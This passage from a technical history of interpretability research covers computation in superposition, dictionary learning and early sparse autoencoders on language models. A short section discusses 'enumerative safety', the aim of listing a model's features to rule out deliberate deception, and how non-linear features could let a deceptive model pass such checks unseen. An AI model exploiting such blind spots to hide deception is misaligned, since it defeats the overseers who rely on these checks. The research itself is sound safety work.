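Each absolute value depends on only one feature. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, considered this almost no computation and chose a task that combines features. The input is a list of features that are each on or off, with only a few on at once. For every pair, the network must compute whether both features are on (their AND). One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so a thousand features would require one neuron for each of 499,500 pairs.

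Hänni and colleagues' construction uses each neuron to compute many ANDs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. The average output of all the neurons connected to both A and B approximates the AND of A and B. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, one of which also connects to C. If only A and B are on, all 20 output 1 and the average is 1. If only A and C are on, just the neuron connected to C fires, and the average is 0.05, close to the correct answer of 0. They proved that, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required width grows only as a power of log m. If the input features are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m.

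These results describe growth rates and are a poor guide to actual network sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula contains (log₂ m)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The formula also divides by the square of the permitted error, so with an error of 0.1 and a constant of 1, it gives 2.5 trillion neurons. That is five times as many as a network with one neuron per pair of features would have.

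Depth causes another problem, because small reading errors in one layer become larger errors in the next. Hänni and colleagues put a layer that cleans up the features after each layer that computes. They concluded that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width d could then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, which is a million for a network of width 10,000. This is the closest the theory comes to the 2022 picture. If real models clean up features this way, they should correct small disturbances to their activations. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, an experiment in which small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affected its output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions later perturbation experiments suggesting that large language models correct specific features.

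### Computing takes more room than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024) asked instead how few neurons could be enough, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their argument applies even to a layer that only rearranges a million features, moving each feature's value to another feature's place. There are 1,000,000! possible rearrangements, and an architecture that can perform any of them needs different parameters for each. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million, bits. At one bit per weight, a single square weight matrix needs about 4,300 neurons on each side. Storing a million sparse features, by contrast, takes a number of dimensions proportional to log₂(1,000,000), which is about 20.

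In general, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, given a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas the number they can store may grow exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also found a construction that nearly reaches their limit, using √m′ × log m′ neurons. Part of it gives each output its own random set of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to that set. In later work with Dan Alistarh, they found the same arrangement in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

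Adler and Shavit's lower bound is compatible with Hänni and colleagues' network, which computes about m²/2 ANDs with far fewer than m neurons, because the tasks are different. Hänni and colleagues' network always computes the same complete list of ANDs, so its weights don't have to record which functions to compute. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any task in a large family, and as Shi and colleagues note, it doesn't limit a single specialized function. Memorized facts look more like Adler and Shavit's case, since names alone don't determine who plays which sport and the parameters have to record it. Both theories deal with on-off features, though, and the size of Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of features active at once.

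*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the framework from single ANDs to whole small networks packed into a larger one. How many fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count, which agrees with the counting argument. The original calculation of how errors build up over several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* changed the construction to fix it. *Rotations in Superposition* then tested the new version in a network with handwritten weights. In the discussion of that work, one participant reported that the framework holds in some regime, but that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition there.

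### Whether training finds these solutions

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a toy network that seemed to show that training can. The network had 50 neurons and was trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network that computes 50 of these perfectly and ignores the rest has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, and the trained network's loss was lower.

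Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Braun and colleagues had encoded the 100 features as random, nearly perpendicular directions, and a residual connection copied the input straight to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, each copied feature carried traces of the others. The 50 neurons were in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes these traces. When Bhagat and colleagues trained the network without M, the advantage disappeared. When they continued training a network from the M setup on clean data, it immediately returned to the naive loss. They included "probably" in the title because they could not fully explain the trained weights.

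In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and raised errors to the fourth power in the loss instead of squaring them. With squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5. With the fourth power, the single error adds 1 and the four smaller ones add 0.25 in total, so training favors spreading errors out. The network trained with squared error still computed half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power, or any other exponent above 2 that they tried, it computed all 100 about equally well.

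In the fourth-power network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values to another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output became the second feature in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from a list of each feature's neurons plus three numbers, and the loss rose by only 13%. The best alternative without superposition had a loss 26 times the trained network's. Sharing neurons still reduced the outputs to about 81% of their correct size.

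Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is largely one group of researchers correcting its own work. There is now good evidence that training *can* produce computation in superposition. But this task needed an unusual loss, while storage in superposition appears readily under squared error, so evidence that a model stores features in superposition is weak evidence that it also computes in superposition. Language models are trained on yet another loss, the error in predicting the next token, and these toy models don't settle whether that loss leads to computation in superposition.

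### Whether there is one larger network to recover

Even if a real model computes in superposition, researchers can recover "the" larger network only if the model's activations determine a single list of features. In the layer that stores dog and car, the activation vector is the sum of the two directions when both are present. A list with the entries "dog" and "car" explains this with two active features, and a list that adds a third entry, "dog and car", explains it with one. Both lists reconstruct the activations perfectly, so accurate reconstruction is not enough to choose between them, and the longer list is sparser on these pictures. Shi and colleagues review theorems showing that the true directions can be recovered under explicit assumptions, such as very strong sparsity.

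The list would also have to contain only features that the model uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A larger network that included everything readable would contain many functions that no later layer depends on. They warned that linear probes (classifiers trained to read a named property from activations) can find such unused features, and that sparse autoencoders possibly can too. Showing that a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the effect on later layers.

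Finding the correct features would not be enough to recover the larger network, because the connections between them are compressed too. In the earlier example, with dog, car and tree 120 degrees apart, the larger network would copy each feature and have no connection from dog to car. The compressed version has an effective weight of −0.5 between dog and car. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and think they may be the main obstacle to understanding a model as a whole. In a simple toy model, two training runs agreed on the real weights and disagreed on the interference, which suggests a way to separate them. In a more complicated model, real and interference weights overlapped in size. Weights can also be shared in ways that are hard to undo. If two features point in opposite directions and the larger network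 doubles each of them, a single weight of 2 doubles both in the small network.

Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applied the expansion to a real language model, rewriting its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Some were plainly interference. For example, the largest weight from the token "IN" to an output favored "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

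That much pruning fits the idea of a sparse network hidden in a dense one, but about 50 million connections remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would leave fewer. All 50 million derive from the model's few million parameters, so they can't be independent facts about it. The original weights are a much shorter description of the model, and it is not yet known whether any sparse network comes close to that length.

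## Why dictionary learning was chosen, 2022 to 2023

In the toy-model paper's section on strategy, Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition blocked the most promising route they knew to showing that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They described three ways to deal with superposition. Within about a year, Anthropic and several outside researchers had settled on one of them, dictionary learning.

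### Listing every feature

Tests can show that a model behaves well on the inputs someone has tried, but not that it will *never* deceive anyone on any input. Elhage and colleagues proposed making claims about all of the model's features instead, since those claims would hold for every input. A full list of features might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. The paper's contributions section credits Nelson Elhage with recognizing the importance of this aim, which it calls "enumerative safety", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with developing it.

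Elhage and colleagues expected the list of features to include some for deception, because a model that knows about the world also has to represent bad behavior, for example to follow the plot of a novel. Their claim would therefore have to be about the circuits that use those features, which requires knowing the connections as well as the features.

Without superposition, listing the features would be fairly easy. If features lined up with neurons, researchers could go through the neurons. Otherwise, they could find one meaningful direction, remove it from the activations and search what remains. This second method fails when directions overlap. In the earlier example of dog, car and tree, removing the dog direction, (1, 0), changes car from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87) and tree from (−0.5, −0.87) to (0, −0.87). Only one dimension is left, so researchers would find only two directions for three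 features.

The safety argument also requires the list to be complete, or close to it. One missing feature can make a claim about all features false, and the paper offered no way to tell when a list was finished. Size is also a problem, because a model like GPT-3 has millions of neurons, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had pointed out a few months earlier in *Softmax Linear Units*. Even if contractors explained every neuron correctly, nobody could take in the result without a further way to summarize it.

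### Three remedies

The first remedy was to train models that have no superposition. In the toy model, this takes one extra loss term, λ‖h‖₁, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The model drops features that are not important enough to justify the penalty, and the remaining features no longer have to share dimensions. The penalty also raises the loss on the original task. Elhage and colleagues expected this increase to be large in language models, because a network with superposition probably performs as well as a much larger one without it.

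"Toy Models of Superposition" described a possible way to eliminate superposition without hurting performance. Computation limits the size of a model more than the number of neurons does, and some designs can add neurons without adding much computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each input, so neurons specialized in German need not run on French text. If a model spent computation only on the neurons that fire, it could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without extra computation. The abrupt phase changes in the toy model were also encouraging, because they suggested that some conditions eliminate superposition completely. Even a superposition-free model that performed badly would be useful, because its neurons would provide a known list of features for testing other methods.

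Early results on this remedy were encouraging. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer described a way to initialize and train toy models that made them monosemantic, and said that in some limits this might have no drawback.

The second remedy was to leave the model as it is and search afterwards for an overcomplete basis, a set of more directions than there are dimensions. This is dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field had applied to photographs. Here it takes a table H of a layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and looks for two tables A and B such that H ≈ AB. Each row of B is a feature direction, and each row of A, which is mostly zeros, gives the strengths of the features on one input.

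Because the model doesn't change, its performance doesn't suffer, but Elhage and colleagues foresaw several difficulties. Nobody knows how many rows B should have. For a large language model, H could have millions of columns and billions of rows, and the list of features might need to be a thousand times longer than the list of neurons. The directions would also be "virtual neurons", one step removed from the units that the network computes with. Finally, interference raises the loss during training, which creates pressure to reduce the overlap, but researchers studying a finished model have to work with whatever overlap remains.

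The third remedy was to reduce superposition somewhat during training and decode the rest afterwards. A small reduction should barely affect performance, because a trained model should have roughly the amount of superposition that minimizes its loss, and small changes near a smooth minimum barely change the loss. This argument doesn't establish how much easier the reduction would make the decoding.

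### A shared goal by November 2022

These ideas spread quickly among the few groups working on interpretability. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* on 16 November 2022, nine weeks after the toy-model paper. It summarized discussions among researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and some independent researchers. Its first research topic is "Solving superposition". Conjecture defined a solution as the ability to list all of a network's features, repeated the three remedies, and reported that multiple organizations were pursuing them.

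Conjecture's summary is good evidence that the goal and its vocabulary had spread, but weaker evidence that researchers agreed. Conjecture warned that the summary was its own interpretation and might misrepresent the other researchers. Tristan Hume and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, had also commented on the draft, which may explain some of the shared wording. Researchers still disagreed about how central superposition was and whether anyone could solve it.

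In the same document, Conjecture wrote, "We've been blaming superposition for rather a lot of our interpretability woes," and gave an early warning that solving it was unlikely to solve interpretability as a whole. One concern was that networks might represent some features non-linearly. For example, a network might use similar directions for two features and distinguish them by the length of the activation vector. A list of directions would not separate the two, and someone who looked only at the linear features might then decide that a capable model was safe when it wasn't.

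Another concern was that representations might be messy. Some researchers expected to find identifiable features and circuits. The opposite view was that networks learn dense compressions of correlations in the world, which do not break down into anything people can understand. Most of the researchers expected large language models to fall somewhere between. Someone who expects a mess has less reason to look for individual features and more reason to build higher-level causal models of a network's behavior. Dictionary learning assumes that the first view is at least roughly right.

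### Why Anthropic gave up on models without superposition

Anthropic had started with the first remedy. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that avoiding superposition during training, if possible, would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. They changed the activation function in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The new function multiplies each number in a layer by its softmax, which is a share between 0 and 1:

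SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The shares add up to 1, and the largest numbers get most of the total, so an input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors features that line up with single neurons.

On its own, the new function made neurons easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size, removed the performance loss. The researchers then judged neurons from the new and ordinary models without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable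 neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 judged from each model, which could easily be chance.

LayerNorm restored performance but also seems to have restored superposition, because it enlarges activations that are small overall, including the spread-out features that the softmax has just shrunk. One neuron appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after LayerNorm its weaker activations were much more often unrelated to those words. Elhage and colleagues took the loss and recovery of performance as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition in language models. They later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about its weaker ones.

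Anthropic then tried more extreme versions of the idea. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, which represents features by combinations of neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained why with a small example. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and exactly one is present at a time. Each feature determines the next token, so token A follows feature A, and so on. The model has one neuron and predicts the next token only from whether that neuron fires. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

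If the neuron fires only for A, the model assigns A probability 1 whenever A is present, so the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, it can only give B, C and D a probability of 1/3 each, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is instead polysemantic and fires for both A and B, two candidates remain in every case, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

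This is because the rest of the model receives only an on-or-off signal from the neuron, and such a signal carries the most information when on and off are equally likely. Most features in language are rare, so a neuron that fires for just one of them is off nearly all the time. The result would reverse for a common enough feature. If A made up half of all cases and the others a sixth each, firing only for A would give a loss of (1/2) ln 3, or 0.55. No other firing pattern would give a lower loss.

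This kind of polysemanticity is arguably worse than superposition. In superposition, other neurons help show which feature is present. Here nothing distinguishes A from B, so no later analysis of the neuron's output could separate them.

The loss function matters too. Suppose the loss were the squared error between the model's four probabilities and targets of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other three.

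| Loss function | Neuron fires for A only | Neuron fires for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Monosemantic and polysemantic solutions tie under squared error, and Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can even favor the monosemantic one when some features matter more than others. Language models train on cross-entropy, which favors merging features. Dictionary learning minimizes the squared error of a reconstruction, so its loss doesn't have the same built-in bias, though in a tie it doesn't favor separating features either.

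Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later described one of these sparse models, a one-layer model in which a single neuron responded to "it's", "and/" and phrases such as "many of". No other neuron fired to tell the cases apart. The model still made sensible predictions for each, because it combined the neuron with the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. When the researchers removed this route by replacing the residual stream with the layer's output, one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words like "was" and "had" when this neuron fired weakly, and "acy" when it fired strongly.

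Anthropic showed with a three-feature example how a network can read several features from one neuron. The neuron outputs 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the scores for the three answers are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, where x is the neuron's output. At x = 1 the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so A wins. At x = 2 they are 2, 3 and 2, so B wins, and at x = 3 they are 3, 6 and 7, so C wins. The neuron represents each feature by the size of its activation rather than by a direction. Conjecture had warned about this kind of non-linear representation, and in this case the attempt to remove superposition had produced it.

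Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach was "fundamentally non-viable" for language models, which is a stronger claim than the example can prove. A model with one neuron for each feature wouldn't have the shortage that makes sharing neurons worthwhile, and mixture-of-experts models were meant to provide more neurons with little extra compute. The example does explain why making activations sparse isn't enough when neurons are scarce, and the trained models behaved consistently with that explanation. Jermyn, who had reported monosemantic toy models in 2022, was a core contributor to the 2023 paper.

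### From dictionary learning to sparse autoencoders

After the first remedy was given up, it was still unclear which form of dictionary learning to use. Anthropic began with small networks that classify handwritten digits, expecting them to be easier than language models. The learned features often looked interpretable and seemed to be templates for different ways of drawing each digit. But the researchers could not tell whether the networks used these templates or they were just clusters of similar images. They had also hoped the reconstruction error would level off abruptly at some number of features, hinting at the true number, but it did not. A low error required either letting many features be active on each image or using about as many features as there were images. The team found the problem harder than expected and moved on to language models.

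Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms before choosing the sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs activations through a wide, mostly inactive hidden layer. They wanted a method that could scale to training on 8 billion activation vectors. They were also concerned that a classic algorithm might be too powerful. It can search at length for the best combination of features to represent each vector, so it might find features that the language model can't access. A sparse autoencoder computes its features with one set of weights and a ReLU, much like a layer of the model. This makes it less likely to find features the model can't access, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses the features it finds.

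### Whether the toy-model paper caused the turn

Several researchers say that the toy-model paper influenced their work. In a comment on it, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture wrote that its results and "the strategic picture it paints" had inspired them to work on the second remedy. Their December 2022 report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, begins by citing Anthropic's results as motivation for finding a method to do this. They also borrowed the toy-model paper's strategy, testing an autoencoder on synthetic data with known features before trying it on a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), also starts from superposition and says that it builds on Sharkey's work. Bricken and colleagues describe the projects outside Anthropic as responses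 to the toy-model paper.

Anthropic's own statements fit this account, but they are less independent evidence. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that the team was focused on resolving superposition, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) from the same month includes a note titled "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning". Many of the people involved had written the toy-model paper, so they were continuing their own plan. Even the outside group was in contact with them, since Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, commented on Conjecture's report before it came out.

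The main evidence on the other side is that dictionary learning had already been applied to language models. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Olshausen, used it on BERT, a 12-layer language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, a year and a half before the toy-model paper. They assumed that each activation vector is a "sparse linear superposition" of what they called transformer factors, and they learned one dictionary for all the layers together, typically with more factors than dimensions. They also built a website where readers could explore the results.

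One of their factors tracked the word "left" in the sense of "departed". In the model's input, it responded to all senses of the word alike, but by the fourth layer it responded mainly to the verb. A simple classifier using only this factor's activation identified the verb with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Other factors responded to runs of adjectives, or to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

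The toy-model paper was therefore not the source of the method or of the idea that a language model's activations are sparse sums. Yun and colleagues, however, offered a visualization tool. They did not explain why a network would have more features than dimensions, or connect a complete list of features to safety. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is similar to Yun's, but they present it as building on Sharkey's, which itself builds on the toy-model paper. Elhage and colleagues added the toy-model paper's section on sparse coding after publication, and thanked Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related research they had missed.

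Concern about superposition also predated the toy-model paper. *Softmax Linear Units* describes superposition as the default explanation of polysemanticity among interpretability researchers, who accepted it on little evidence because it seemed more intuitively compelling than the alternatives. The toy-model paper gave a demonstration and a plan to people already inclined to believe the hypothesis. It presented dictionary learning as only one of three remedies and openly discussed the method's problems. Anthropic chose dictionary learning because its sparse models had failed, and Conjecture's early tests on synthetic data gave other researchers a simple method to try.

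Sharkey and colleagues specifically credit the toy-model paper's results and strategy, and they do not mention its pentagons or interactive format. People do not always know what persuaded them, and introductions conventionally name respected predecessors. Still, the most direct testimony suggests that the paper influenced these first projects mainly by giving researchers a well-defined problem, a reason to care about it and a way to test solutions.

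## The first sparse autoencoders on language models, 2022 to 2023

The method that Conjecture tried in 2022, and that Anthropic adopted after its sparse models failed, fits into four lines. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, x is an activation vector from the language model, whose own weights stay fixed:

x̄ = x − b_d

f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

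The encoder, W_e, takes the vector's dot product with one direction per latent, adds a bias and applies a ReLU to give the latent activations, f. Each column of the decoder, W_d, is one latent's direction in activation space. The reconstruction, x̂, is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus b_d. The autoencoder also subtracts b_d from x before encoding, so the latents only have to represent how x differs from a fixed, typical vector.

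Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower L, averaged over many activation vectors. The first term of L is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. The decoder directions must have length 1, because without this constraint training could double every direction, halve every latent, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

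### A reconstruction by hand

Suppose the directions for dog, car and tree lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and an autoencoder with three latents has learned them in both its encoder and its decoder. Dog alone at strength 3 gives the vector (3, 0). The encoder computes 3, −1.5 and −1.5, the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0), which equals the input.

Other latent values would reconstruct the vector equally well, because the three directions add up to zero and raising all three latents by the same amount does not change the output. With λ = 1, the options compare as follows.

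| Latents (dog, car, tree) | Reconstruction | Squared error | L1 penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | (3, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5, 0, 0 | (2.5, 0) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The first two rows have the same squared error, but the penalty gives the sparse one a lower loss. The loss is lowest at 2.5, however, which is below the true strength. The best value is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if the dog's strength is less than λ/2. Lee Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to undershoot in this way, and a reader commenting on Conjecture's report worked out the same effect for a target of 2, where the best value is 1.5.

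The encoder can also miss an object that is in the picture. If the picture contains the dog at 3 and a car at 1, the vector is (2.5, 0.87) and the readings are 2.5, −0.5 and −2. Only the dog latent fires, so the encoder misses the car. An algorithm that searched through combinations would find 3 and 1, because every other exact reconstruction with non-negative latents has a larger total. The encoder can't do this because it computes only one weighted sum per latent, though the overlaps are much smaller in a wide layer than in a plane.

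A sparse autoencoder can use different encoder and decoder directions for the same feature. Cunningham and colleagues tied the two together, which halved the memory needed, because they expected the same direction to work for both detecting and representing a feature. Anthropic's team left them separate and found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which made each latent less likely to activate on the other's feature. In his replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

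### Dead latents

A latent that outputs zero on every input gets no training signal, because small changes to its weights leave the output at zero. It is dead, and it usually stays dead. Bricken and colleagues revived such latents by resampling them at four points early in training:

1. They listed every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 training steps.
2. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activation vectors and drew one vector for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with three times the loss of another was nine times as likely to come up.
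3. They rescaled the chosen vector to length 1 and made it the latent's new decoder direction. The new encoder direction was the same vector at a fifth of the usual length, with a bias of zero.

The revived latents therefore started on the inputs the dictionary reconstructed worst, but at first fired too weakly to disturb the other latents. Resampling helped with dead latents but did not solve the problem. In February 2024, Anthropic was still investigating why latents died in very wide autoencoders.

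### Recovering features that the researchers had planted

Low loss doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the directions that generated its data. Robert Huben, in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), described the recovery problem as a game. One player secretly chooses three features, say the x, y and z axes, and shows the other only points where at most two features are present. Every point then lies in one of three planes. The second player can recover the axes because they are the lines where the planes meet.

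Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at Conjecture, ran a larger version in December 2022. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, each standing for a feature, and generated activation vectors by adding up a few of them at a time. To make the data more like a real network's, they made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. Then they trained autoencoders on the vectors without giving them the directions.

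They measured success by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), the cosine of the angle between each true feature and the learned direction closest to it, averaged over all the true features. A perfect dictionary scores 1. If a dictionary contained dog and car exactly, and its nearest direction to tree was 60 degrees off, it would score (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. Duplicates and useless extra latents don't lower the score.

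The autoencoders recovered the true features almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought that an autoencoder might well reconstruct the data using other directions. The penalty λ had to be between about 0.03 and 0.3, but the dictionary could be up to eight times larger than the true number of features. When λ was too low, the autoencoders still reconstructed the data well but recovered the features badly.

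Nobody can compute this score for a real model, so the team looked for signs of success that didn't require knowing the true features. In the synthetic data, dead latents began to appear once the dictionary was larger than the number of true features. Near the right λ, both parts of the loss stayed roughly flat as λ changed. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed with each other when they were big enough, since there is only one correct set of features among many possible ones.

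### The same tests on a language model

All of these signs looked different when Conjecture applied the method to a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. In the second layer, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents. The loss had no clear peak to identify the best settings, and dictionaries of different sizes had often learned quite different directions. Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implied more than 100,000 features in a model only 256 dimensions wide. The researchers described this as very weak evidence, and Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously.

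If it had been right, extracting a model's features might have taken more compute than training the model. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive, an approach Anthropic later rejected. They also listed possible reasons for the mismatch, including too little training, noise in real activations, and real features not having single fixed directions.

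Too little training became the favored explanation. In April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported results in *Minor sparse coding update* for a much smaller transformer, with 16 dimensions in its residual stream instead of 256. They also made the synthetic data harder, with eight features per dimension. The plots for the language model and the synthetic data now looked much more alike. Some latents had clear meanings, such as the period after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But in a random sample of 31, the researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and other labels combined things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

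Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs then repeated the work and released their code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced the synthetic results and also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. For *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), they trained a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and compared dictionaries of different sizes latent by latent. The similarities formed two clusters. Some latents had a near-copy in a larger dictionary, while others were about as close to their best match as random directions. As dictionaries grew, they shared more latents, but the number of unmatched latents increased faster.

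That pattern only partly supports the idea of a single right answer. A stable set of directions does seem to exist, though it was not visible in an average such as MMCS. But the unmatched latents remained, and longer training improved the agreement so slowly that Cunningham and Riggs could not tell whether it would ever be complete. They also found that larger dictionaries had needed a larger λ in Conjecture's work because Conjecture had divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents. Without the division, one value worked for a wide range of sizes.

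Sharkey later guessed that his own 2022 report had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months.

### Latents against neurons and other directions

Dictionaries contain too many latents for people to examine individually, so Cunningham used an automated score from OpenAI. GPT-4 takes five passages on which a latent fires strongly and generates a short description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten further passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

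An early test showed how this score can mislead. In *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (July 2023), the latents scored clearly higher than neurons inside a layer of Pythia-70M, a small public language model, but no higher than the coordinate axes in the residual stream. When Cunningham scored the strong passages and the random passages separately, the latents scored higher than the axes on both. Some axes stay high throughout any passage full of numbers, so the description "numeric values" separates those passages from the rest and gets a good combined score. But it helps predict almost nothing about individual tokens. This explanation is convincing, but Cunningham looked for it only after a disappointing result.

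Cunningham and colleagues published the full study in September 2023 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. They compared the autoencoders' latents with the coordinate axes, with random directions, and with directions found by two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, while ICA looks for directions along which the values are statistically independent.

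Latents now scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, including on the combined score. Their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were hardly better than any of the alternatives. Scores also varied a lot between latents. The first five in one dictionary, listed in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

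In a second experiment, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the latents affect what the model does. The model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob. They ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and saved the latent activations. They then ran it on the original sentence, replaced some of the latents' values with the saved ones, and measured how closely the model's predictions matched those for the Vanessa version. Replacing a few latents brought the predictions as close as replacing a larger number of PCA directions did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity.

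The reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's output, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so this was serious damage to an already weak model. Inside the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between attention layers), so many latents died that there were sometimes fewer live latents than neurons.

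Two findings from the appendices bear on superposition. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, so a good interpretability score is evidence only that sparse directions are easier to describe, not that a layer holds more features than dimensions. And when the researchers varied λ, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural number of active features. They took this as some evidence against a single correct way to divide up the activations, although they assume in their method section that each activation vector is a sparse sum of "ground truth network features".

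### Five hundred and twelve neurons

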